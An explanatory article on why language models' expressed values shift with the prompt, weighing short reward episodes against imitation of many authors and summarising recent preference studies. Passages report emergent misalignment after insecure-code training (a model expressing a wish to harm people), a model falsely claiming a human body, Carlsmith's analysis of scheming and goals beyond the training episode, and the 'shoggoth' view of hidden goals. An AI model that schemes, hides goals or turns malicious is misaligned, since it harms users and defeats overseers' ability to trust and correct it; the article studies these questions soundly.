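# Why Language Models' Values Shift with the Prompt: Short Reward Episodes or Imitation of Many Authors

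## What does it mean for a language model's values to depend on context?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. The continuation often expresses a preference. Researchers study these preferences by asking a model thousands of questions that compare two options, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture, or whether it is better to avert a death or to receive a sum of money. Some concluded from such tests that each large model has its own value system, stable enough to measure. Others found that a model's choices change with the task around the question. Context-dependence is a systematic change in the values or preferences a model expresses when the surrounding prompt changes but the question does not.

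Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, made different choices when the same question appeared in different contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had it compare Brazil with the United States on six points, from "better vibes" to life expectancy, twenty times in each order. When the question stood alone, the model chose the United States in about 94 per cent of the decisions that stayed the same when the order was reversed. When the prompt opened with "You are writing a Reddit post", no statistically significant preference remained. The preference returned at full strength when the prompt asked for a school essay. These figures pool all six points, so under the Reddit prompt a preference for Brazil on some points may be cancelling a preference for the United States on others.

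They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rank outcomes that included averting one death in each of seven world regions and preventing an AI system from modifying itself. The model ranked preventing the self-modification above averting the death for six of the seven regions when the comparison was made inside a school essay, but for none when it was asked the plain question.

The deployment context is the larger task that contains a question, such as writing a forum post or an essay. On their project page, Trhlik and colleagues print the prompt lines that set this context. The plain version ends "Write a comparison and declare which option you prefer", and the Reddit version ends "Write a Reddit post arguing your position and declare which option you prefer". Only the Reddit version asks for an argument, but the choices still varied with the opening line in a further run on the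 same Llama model, in which they removed the writing task and ended every version with the same instruction to output only a choice. The plain version also seems to supply a context, since models answered it in formal, heavily hedged prose, much as they would write an essay.

### Four kinds of variation

A model's answers vary for several reasons, including mundane ones such as chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software then draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "Brazil" one time and "the United States" the next. Researchers can account for this by repeating the prompt, because a model with a 60% chance of giving one answer will give it roughly 60% of the time over enough trials. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and when Trhlik and colleagues varied it, Llama's country rankings barely changed.

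Models' answers also depend on the form of a question. Models may favour whichever option comes first, which is why careful experimenters ask in both orders. Replacing a word with a synonym may change the answer, and so may the format of the reply. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a write-up of tests on small commercial models, reports that ratings of the same tasks differed between free-form and structured answers. The distinction between these effects and context-dependence is not perfectly sharp, since a context like "You are writing a Reddit post" is also just a few words in the prompt, but a paraphrase doesn't change what the model is asked to do. On Llama, rewording the prompt also produced a significant shift only about a quarter as often as changing the deployment context did.

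A model's answers can also change because the prompt asks it to play a character. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) told models to be Gandalf, among other characters, and then gave them a standard psychology questionnaire on ten basic values, such as tradition and benevolence. A model that answers as Gandalf is following an instruction, so it is unsurprising if its answers differ from those of a model playing another character.

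In the same study, though, each model first held a short conversation with another copy of itself, which played the human. The topic was grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke, and had nothing to do with values. In many of the 21 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the order of the values still shifted with the topic, including when the prompt contained no character. *Storytelling makes GPT-3.5 deontologist*, a post about an even older model, had raised the same difficulty of telling whether a measured behaviour belongs to the model or to the ordinary dialogue in which it was measured.

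This unrequested change in expressed values is the puzzle. Some experimental conditions are borderline. One of the deployment contexts that Trhlik and colleagues used is a video blog script, which has to be in the first person. The model therefore speaks as the person on camera, which is close to being asked to play somebody. Writing a news article or a school essay doesn't involve such a request.

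"Value" here means a pattern in a model's choices. If a model reliably picks one outcome over another when the question is repeated and the order of the options is swapped, it expresses a preference in that context. This doesn't show whether the model experiences anything when it chooses, and the two explanations below don't depend on whether it does.

### From a forum thread to a reward

Both explanations depend on how developers train these models, and one example can show the stages of training. Suppose someone on a forum asks whether Brazil or the United States has the more interesting culture, and the first reply is "Brazil, easily."

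In pretraining, the first stage, the thread is one of a vast number of documents, and the model's task is to predict each token from the text before it. When the model reaches the reply, it gives some probability to "Brazil". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "Brazil" becomes slightly more probable after similar text. Another document, a pupil's essay, answers the same question with "the United States". Training on the essay makes that answer more probable instead, mostly after text that resembles a pupil's essay. Neither adjustment depends on which writer was right.

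The result is a base model, not yet an assistant. If you type the question into it, it may reply, add a second question, or continue with an advertisement, depending on what usually follows such text.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the question and an example answer, perhaps a courteous paragraph that weighs both countries. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from far fewer texts, nearly all of which show the assistant behaving as the developer wants.

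In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, often several, instead of learning from an example answer, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a program, or a second model trained to predict people's judgments. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse, without a separate grader. Both methods work one prompt at a time.

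A reward episode is the stretch of model output that receives a single score. In the simplest case, called a single-turn episode, it consists of one prompt and one answer. Suppose the balanced paragraph about Brazil scores well. Later in training, a different prompt asks for a Reddit post on the same subject, the model writes a rousing case for Brazil, and that scores well too. Each score depends only on its own answer, so the model gets no reward for making the two agree. What it learns from one answer can still affect the other, because the same parameters produce both.

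The pressure from a score may not end where the scoring stops. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the developer chooses to reward at the end, such as a game of chess or one user's chat with a bot. The incentivized episode is the span of consequences to which the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the parameters) are sensitive. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything beyond that span. The two are often close, but Carlsmith warns against assuming they are the same. He describes an agent that can, each day, take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day is the episode, the agent should take the point, and simple policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, do learn to take it. But another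 algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away in experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), even though it was set to ignore reward on later days.

Carlsmith is writing about how far ahead in time a model's goals extend, which is different from whether its values agree across unrelated prompts, but one of his points applies to both. A model rewarded only for gold coins collected within ten minutes might still learn the goal of collecting gold coins forever, because that goal is simpler in some way or because training doesn't push against it hard enough to remove it. Likewise, a model rewarded one answer at a time might still end up with consistent values, because short episodes don't penalise consistency even though they don't reward it.

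### Two explanations, and some others

The imitation explanation attributes the shift to pretraining. To predict both the forum reply and the pupil's essay, a model has to infer from the surrounding text what sort of person is writing and adjust its answer to match. A model with one fixed opinion about Brazil would predict at least one of them badly. On this view, the habit persists after post-training, so a request for a Reddit post still leads the model to simulate a different persona (a character with its own traits and opinions) than a request for a school essay does. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this explanation because they found the effect in all five models they tested, which come from developers in three countries and have two different internal designs. This is weak support, because all five models had also been through post-training, and developers in different countries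 can share a training recipe as easily as a text collection.

The short-episode explanation is that reward training makes a model's values depend on context. If each answer is scored separately, the policy that earns the most reward is whatever works best for the prompt at hand, and a model can learn one set of priorities for forum posts and another for essays without losing reward. *RL creates split personas*, an online essay, argues similarly that acting on whichever beliefs are most useful in the situation is an optimal strategy, perhaps one that is easier to find than a single coherent outlook, and that reinforcement learning does not push a model towards a consistent persona.

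Other explanations are possible. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning may be inconsistent if different people wrote the sample essays and the sample forum posts. Graders may also like boldness in a post and balance in an essay. Such context-varying reward would favour different values in different kinds of prompt, however long the episodes were. Developers also deliberately train models to adapt to the task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, found that ten models readily rearranged the values they expressed to suit an objective set by the task, but only within limits. A model trained to adapt in this way might treat "write a Reddit post" as a mild instruction about values.

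The model may instead be predicting what the user wants to read. Trhlik and colleagues concede that their experiments cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. This limitation matters less for their claim that the model's choices change than for explaining why they change.

Another suggestion is that some of the incoherence has nothing to do with characters. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the view that a persona coexists with miscellaneous habits, which presumably earned reward in training and serve no purpose outside it. The discussion also includes a flat rejection of that view as empirically wrong.

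### Where an inconsistency starts and why it lasts

"What causes context-dependence?" can mean either where the inconsistency came from or why later training did not remove it. Pretraining on text by many authors might produce all of the inconsistency, while short reward episodes explain why it persists. Both explanations would then be correct, and their supporters would be answering different questions rather than contradicting each other.

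Comparing the same model before and after post-training helps separate the questions. An inconsistency already present in the base model did not originate in reward training, though reward training may have failed to remove it. If an inconsistency appears only after post-training, imitation alone did not cause it. Kovač and colleagues made this kind of comparison in runs without assigned characters, and every tuned model kept its values in a steadier order across topics than its base version did. This seems consistent with pretraining creating the instability and post-training reducing it without eliminating it. But base models are poor at answering questionnaires, so some of their instability may be confusion about the format.

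Reward training could also assign one of a model's existing voices to each kind of prompt, or build something unlike any human author. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, another LessWrong post, argues that strong reward training goes beyond selecting among existing personas, because it can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. Choosing a more careful human-like character over a less careful one should not have that effect.

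The cause matters in practice because developers now train models on long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps, such as searching files and running code, before it receives a score. If short episodes cause the shifts, this training may make models more consistent as a by-product, since a model that changes its priorities halfway through a long job will tend to do the job badly. If imitation is the cause, it may not, because a model could keep the same values through days of programming and still express different ones in the next forum post. Until the cause is known, a safety test covers little more than the framing it used. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked a human life above the block on AI self-modification in all seven regions when asked the plain question, but in the school essay that ranking held in only one.

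## How far do expressed values shift when only the surrounding task changes?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a prominent case that large language models have coherent value systems. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. Trhlik and colleagues found that their models changed their choices with the writing task. Most of the two teams' results are compatible, although they seem to be opposites.

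### How choices become utilities

To put all the events on one scale, Mazeika and colleagues used a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. It gives every outcome o a utility U(o), a number for how strongly the chooser wants it. The number varies a little from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability of picking x over y is

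P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both variances are 1, the chooser picks x about 76% of the time. If the means are only 0.1 apart, that falls to about 53%, which is close to a coin toss.

A computer then searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. If a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no solution fits well, because A's mean would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The quality of the fit therefore measures how coherent the choices are. Larger language models had better fits, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular in this way.

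Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They estimated how utility grows with the number of lives in each country, then found the numbers at which two countries had equal utility. By this measure, ten American lives had roughly the same utility as one Japanese life for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

They tested the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions and relabelling the options. The results correlated highly each time. The utilities also stayed stable when the prompt began with a software repair job, but the job was unrelated to the preference question that followed. Trhlik and colleagues instead made the choice part of the task, so that a model had to pick an option to finish its article or essay.

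### Fifteen countries, five writing tasks

They tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Qwen3-30B from China, Mistral Small 4 from France, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered under five prompts: the plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, and a video blog script. A model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The two main experiments together produced over 1.2 million choices.

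The first experiment followed up an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who had found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North (roughly, the richer industrial countries) and treated this as a structural bias. Trhlik and colleagues asked six questions about each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people. The other two were about democracy and life expectancy, for which published measurements exist.

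Five prompts make ten pairs, so five models and six questions gave 300 comparisons between contexts. For each comparison, a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test examined every pair of countries separately and then pooled the results to check whether the winner depended on the context. It did in 37% of comparisons, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for the questions of taste and 31% for the other two. Some of these shifts were in factual claims, such as answers about life expectancy, rather than in values.

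The researchers ran the same test on Llama-3.3-70B for other kinds of change. Switching the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), rewording the prompts in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature result is no more than chance would produce. The 10% for rewording rests on only three cases, and the researchers tried only one alternative wording. But a second test, which compared each country's rank, showed a similar gap, with 36% of comparisons for the task against 9% for the wording.

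A significant shift can still be small. On the questions of taste, switching tasks moved a country by an average of about one place out of fifteen in Llama-3.3-70B's rankings, and by six at most. But all five models ranked the Global South higher in the video blog script than they did on average, and the Global North higher in the plain question. In Llama-3.3-70B's rankings on questions of taste, the North led by an average of 2.7 places in the plain question and 0.7 in the script. On the factual questions, the North's lead stayed at 7.5 places in every task, but that is the largest lead possible with seven Northern and eight Southern countries, and it would not change if countries swapped places within either group.

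The main test also leaves out any choice that flipped when the two countries swapped positions. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which keeps picking the same letter, whichever option it stands for, is expressing indifference. If so, leaving out these choices hides part of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same choice in both orders 92% of the time with the plain question, but only 72% of the time in a Reddit post. It may have been indifferent more often in the Reddit post, as well as having different preferences.

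### Broad order, fine order and exchange rates

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues cut the list of outcomes to 50, in six domains: human life, money, animals, AI power, the model's own survival and world events. In each of the five contexts, each model compared every pair of outcomes ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The overall rankings barely changed. The average correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Yet, averaged over the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. That is a lenient criterion. When each pair is counted separately, 21.9% of the comparisons differ.

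Thurstone's formula explains how both results are possible. A cure for Alzheimer's disease and a nuclear war have utilities so far apart that a change of task won't reverse their order, so rankings of a list full of such contrasts will correlate highly across tasks. Averting a death in Europe and averting one in South Asia are much closer, so a slight change in either one's mean utility can reverse their order. The results by domain fit this pattern. Only 7% of the comparisons for world events differed significantly, against 24% for human life and 34% for animals. Qwen's rankings of the 14 outcomes about human life correlated at just 0.42 between its two most dissimilar contexts.

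The evidence on self-preservation is weaker, although Trhlik and colleagues single it out, along with human life, as especially unstable. That domain has only four outcomes, so swapping two adjacent outcomes in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. In three of the five models, the four outcomes never changed order, though they did move relative to the other 46.

These shifts are compatible with the finding that larger models make more coherent choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence under essentially one kind of prompt, and a model could have one set of utilities when it writes essays and another when it writes Reddit posts, with no cyclic preferences in either. They produced a more extreme version of this shift by asking a model to answer as various politicians. The resulting utilities correlated at 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13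 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Their robustness checks also relied on correlations across widely spread outcomes, and such correlations stay high even when closely ranked outcomes swap places.

The newer results do undermine the idea that a model has one exact scale on which researchers can weigh one life against another. It is harder to say how badly, because Trhlik and colleagues did not repeat their rewording control for utilities. Some of the small changes in ranking might also appear if the prompt were only paraphrased.

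Their headline figure for exchange rates is a median ratio of 2.47, averaged over the five models. For every pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest result by the smallest. Sampling noise alone would push this ratio above 1, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. Averaging the shifts between pairs of contexts instead gives 1.55.

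The ratios also depend on the zero point, which Trhlik and colleagues set at the utility of "no change" in every context. Suppose two outcomes lie 4 and 2 units above "no change", a ratio of 2. If a new context lowers the utility of "no change" by 2 units and alters nothing else, the outcomes lie 6 and 4 units above it, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which ranked "no change" much lower in Reddit posts.

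These ratios also can't be read as prices, because they compare utilities, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* compare quantities. When Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of human lives by that of a large sum of money, the result varied with the context by a factor of 1.89, and they conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. But if utility grows with the logarithm of a quantity, as Mazeika and colleagues assumed for their exchange rates, doubling the utility of money takes far more than doubling the sum.

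### Short answers and long ones

Writing the post or essay before choosing seems to amplify the effect of context, at least on exchange rates. Qwen's median exchange-rate factor was 2.33 when it wrote first and 1.36 when it had to choose immediately. (The paper's table for this check lists 2.47 instead of 2.33, but 2.47 is the average of all five models.)

Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied the effect of response length. They inferred the value preferences of five models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, first from short reactions and then from long responses with varying numbers of arguments. Preferences from the short reactions correlated only weakly with those from the long responses. Preferences from any two of the long settings also correlated only weakly, though the settings differed only in the number of arguments. Alignment, meaning training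 towards the behaviour a developer wants, made the models only modestly more consistent.

This result shows more inconsistency than a correlation of 0.96 does, but the two aren't directly comparable. It is easier to be consistent about nuclear war than about which of two respectable values should take priority in an everyday dilemma. Values are also harder to measure in long answers, and noisy measurement weakens any correlation. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that a model's replies to a questionnaire predict what it will argue in an essay. It also suggests that expressed values may shift with context even when the genre and audience stay the same.

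Free writing doesn't always reveal large shifts. In an exploratory experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each and scored them for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context, but the underlying differences were tiny, with a median of 0.3 percentage points. However, these scores measure tone, and a text's recommendations can change while its tone stays the same.

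### Does a shared pattern point to pretraining?

All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested had been through post-training as well as pretraining, so their results don't show that context-dependence comes from pretraining, as they infer. The five included both dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a selection. Comparing the two doesn't help, because neither the pretraining explanation nor the post-training one depends on how many parameters handle a token.

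The shared direction of the shifts is better evidence of a common cause than the fact that they occur. All five models shift towards the Global South when writing a video blog script, which unrelated accidents of training would be unlikely to produce. This suggests a common cause, but it could lie in either imitation or reward training. People who make video blogs may speak warmly of such countries, and the models may have learned to predict that. Or graders at several companies may have preferred scripts that sounded adventurous.

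Trhlik and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found post-training mainly changes style and leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. If that is right, their conclusion is more plausible, but this support comes from the earlier studies, not from the five-model comparison. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version would address the question more directly.

Mazeika and colleagues found a different pattern, that the utilities of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and hypothesised the same cause, overlapping pretraining data. The models they list for most of their experiments are all chat models, so shared post-training could also explain the result.

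Trhlik and colleagues could not rule out that the models were also guessing what the user expected. In Reddit posts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked being in debt and a crash in the American housing market higher than it did elsewhere. This could reflect a preference or a guess at what makes a post provocative. Such guesses might come from predicting what people write for particular readers or from rewards for pleasing a grader, so both explanations remain possible.

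Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of significant shifts in both experiments and Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues remark that more capable models appear to be more sensitive to context.

| Model | Country comparisons that differ (of 60) | Utility comparisons that differ | Average shift in utility rank (places) | Median exchange-rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
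| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

How the models rank for steadiness depends on the measure. Claude is slightly steadier than Llama-3.1-8B by the average size of the shift in utility rank. A count of significant differences partly reflects how noisy a model is, because a small shift is easier to detect in a model that answers consistently. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B had to choose without writing first, its answers agreed more often across the two presentation orders, and the number of significant country comparisons rose from 22 to 41, even though the shifts were generally smaller.

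Claude and Llama-3.1-8B also differ in almost everything that could explain a gap between them, including developer, size, training text and post-training. The two Llama models share a developer but differ in size and release. Which of them shifts more also depends on the measure, since the larger one has a larger number of significant differences in utility rank but a smaller average shift.

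## How could imitating many authors make one model inconsistent?

Suppose a model's training text comes from two kinds of author. Forum writers choose A over B 80% of the time and press writers do so 30% of the time, wherever they write. A model that learns to predict both will still change its answer with the prompt, because this predicts them most accurately.

The reason lies in how pretraining scores a prediction. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a share q of the writers who follow some prompt choose A, and the model gives A the probability p, the average penalty is

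−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. The best predictor therefore reproduces the share of writers who choose A, and to estimate that share it has to estimate who is writing:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(answer | type, prompt)

The sum runs over the types of author. Suppose forum writers choose A with probability 0.8 and news writers with probability 0.3. If a forum prompt makes a forum writer 90% likely, the model chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If a news prompt makes a forum writer only 10% likely, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. The model's probability of choosing A differs by 40 percentage points between the prompts, although each type of writer's probability stays the same. The log-odds gap, which is the difference in the log odds of A over B between the two contexts, is about 1.7.

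A model with one fixed opinion would do worse than one that adapts to the prompt. If forum and news prompts are equally common, its best option is to choose A 55% of the time on every prompt, for an average penalty of 0.69, the same as a coin toss. The model that adapts averages 0.60.

### When disagreement isn't enough

Training on internet text whose authors disagree does not by itself make a model's values depend on context. Suppose the prompts carry no information about the author, and the two types of author are equally common. Then the model chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 after every prompt. Single answers will still vary by chance, but not with the context.

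When there are two types of writer whose habits don't depend on the prompt, the shift between two prompts equals the change in the probability of a forum writer multiplied by the difference between the two types' rates of choosing A. Here, that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If either factor is zero, so is the shift. For example, even if writers disagree bitterly about Brazil, mentioning a forum doesn't shift the model's answers when each camp is equally common on forums and in newspapers.

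Reddit probably meets both conditions. Trhlik and colleagues point out that its users are very unrepresentative of the wider population, and their prompt names the site. Other cases are less clear. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports that unrelated conversations, unrelated paragraphs and text formats all shift expressed values in ways that are hard to predict. The formula covers these shifts only if, for example, a chat about chess is a clue to the writer's values. It may be, but a shift gives little support to an explanation that can't be used to predict its direction.

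The formula is also too flexible if nobody measures the authors. Any pair of percentages can come from one invented type who always picks A, another who never does, and suitable weights. Once the types are measured, the formula does rule something out, since a weighted average can't lie outside the values it averages. If no group of authors chooses A more than 80% of the time in any setting and a model does so 95% of the time, it is doing something besides imitating them. (This assumes the software draws from the model's probabilities unaltered. A low temperature exaggerates whichever answer is already ahead.)

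A plain question to a chatbot also supplies a context, so we shouldn't expect it to produce the 55% either. Trhlik and colleagues found that a plain question produced a distinct set of preferences instead of an average of those produced by other contexts.

The model's own output is also evidence about the author. If the first answer to the uninformative prompt is A, which forum writers give more often, the probability of a forum writer rises from 50% to 73%, and the probability of A on a second, similar question rises from 55% to 66%. If the first answer is B, the probability of A on the second question falls to 41%. An imitator is therefore more consistent within a document than between documents. The evidence in its own output may be part of why Qwen's exchange rates varied more when it wrote the post or essay before choosing, since several hundred tokens of essay identify an author better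 than one opening line does.

### Three consistent people and a circular preference

Mixing authors can produce a different fault, which needs no change of context. Take three equally common types of author who rank three options:

| Author type | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but X and Z prefer A to B, X and Y prefer B to C, and Y and Z prefer C to A. A model that imitates the three equally often will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. No set of average utilities can reproduce these choices, for the reason given earlier for Thurstone's model.

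The cycle depends on asking each question in a fresh conversation. If the model's earlier answers stay in the context, choosing A over B rules out author Y, and then choosing B over C rules out Z. That leaves X, who prefers A to C, so there is no cycle.

The cycle also disappears when one type has more than half the weight, because the model then favors that type's preferred option in every comparison. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, for example, the model picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, but C over A only 40% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of triples were circular in the largest models. Imitation could still produce that result, because a single kind of prompt may give one type most of the weight, or real authors may not disagree in this rotating way.

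### From simulators to the Assistant

The idea that a predictor can imitate many authors without being any of them became popular through "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The blog Astral Codex Ten dates the essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. According to the blog, AI safety writers had spent a decade discussing agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions, and janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's family of text predictors, was none of these.

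In janus's essay, such a model is a simulator, and the characters in its output are simulacra. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern generous people and misers alike without being generous or miserly themselves. In the same way, a text predictor will continue a speech by either. On this view, asking whether the model is consistent confuses the simulator with its simulacra, because a simulacrum can have steady values even though the simulator has none. The essay is mostly about models that have had only pretraining, so it leaves open what happens once a developer trains the simulator to play one character.

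Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author: some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling them by author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the output fitted that kind.

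So the network had learned to infer the author and write accordingly, without any explicit information about authors. Andreas concludes that we should not in any sense expect such a model, taken as a whole, to believe any particular statement, and that only the authors it models have beliefs.

Andreas acknowledges that lists of statements are very different from internet text. He also cites a larger case, a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable and predicted the star rating (good or bad) with 92% accuracy, though the network was trained without ratings. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Real models are less consistent, however. Andreas opens his paper with a model's output in which the narrator claims never to have eaten grilled cheese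 before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea to post-trained assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate a huge range of personas in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, chatbot users mostly interact with that character. They don't claim the idea is original, and they cite both janus and Andreas.

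In this account, training gives the model evidence about what the Assistant is like. The model starts post-training with many hypotheses, and each example answer or rewarded answer strengthens those that would have predicted it and weakens the rest. To foresee what training will do, a developer should therefore ask what sort of person would have written that answer.

This explains some odd results. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to insert security holes into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, started to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. Such results are easy to explain afterwards. Insecure code is more often careless than malicious, so the same account could have explained the first model staying friendly. A follow-up provides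 stronger evidence. Its prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so the code revealed nothing bad about whoever wrote it, and training on essentially the same code no longer made the model malicious.

Marks and colleagues also cite assistants that talk as if they were people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. There is similar evidence from inside the models. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that strongly controls malicious behaviour after training on bad examples also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers warn that this evidence may be biased, because the patterns that current tools can read may be disproportionately those left over from pretraining.

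Later work makes it more likely that the Assistant's character draws on pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training on third-person stories about human characters can transfer their traits to the Assistant, although the stories give no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces persona traits back to models before post-training, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) does the same for emotional content. These findings don't show that the character changes between an essay and a forum post, since a character made from human material could be entirely steady.

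### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant explains. One possibility is that the model is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. (Researchers call this hidden creature a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction.)

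Some observations favour the neutral engine. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a computer file, much as a model fresh from pretraining would. Other observations count against it. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless sum about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the dice, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held over many variations, while the same model before post-training was close to even. Predicting text alone wouldn't favour heads, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced what the model wrote for the user.

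An intermediate view, which matters more for context-dependence, is that post-training might build a simple router that decides which persona to use when. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is lying or inconsistent. Imitation would have supplied both characters and reward would have taught the model when to switch, so each explanation would account for part of the result. The claim that reinforcement learning splits personas describes something similar.

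Heavier post-training could also weaken the account. One reason to expect personas to matter is that, on a common view, post-training mostly draws out what a model can already do. Marks and colleagues think this reason may weaken as developers do more post-training, and the evidence for it is already mixed. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small ones seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Their other reason, which may hold for longer, is that adapting an existing character is an easy way to meet the goals of post-training. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they had no sense that the account was predicting behaviour any less well, though they did not measure this. They consider it plausible that the account will become much less useful.

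### If post-training picks one character, why do the values still shift?

The main objection to the imitation explanation is that a base model may imitate many authors, but developers work hard to turn it into one polite, careful assistant. If they succeed, the model should no longer imitate many authors.

One reply is that they succeed only partly. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single coherent persona, and the prompt narrows the range further. The opening example shows how this could work. Suppose post-training multiplies the odds of the press writer by 20 under every prompt. After the forum prompt, the odds of a forum writer fall from 9:1 to 9:20, and the model chooses A about 46% of the time. After the news prompt, it chooses A 30% of the time. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 15. If post-training multiplies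 the odds by 1,000 instead, the gap shrinks to less than half a point.

Partial selection can also widen the gap between two prompts. Suppose the prompts had initially made a forum writer 99% and 90% likely. The model would then have chosen A about 80% and 75% of the time. Multiplying the odds of the press writer by 20 lowers those figures to 72% and 46%. So a post-trained model can be more context-dependent than its base version without refuting this reply.

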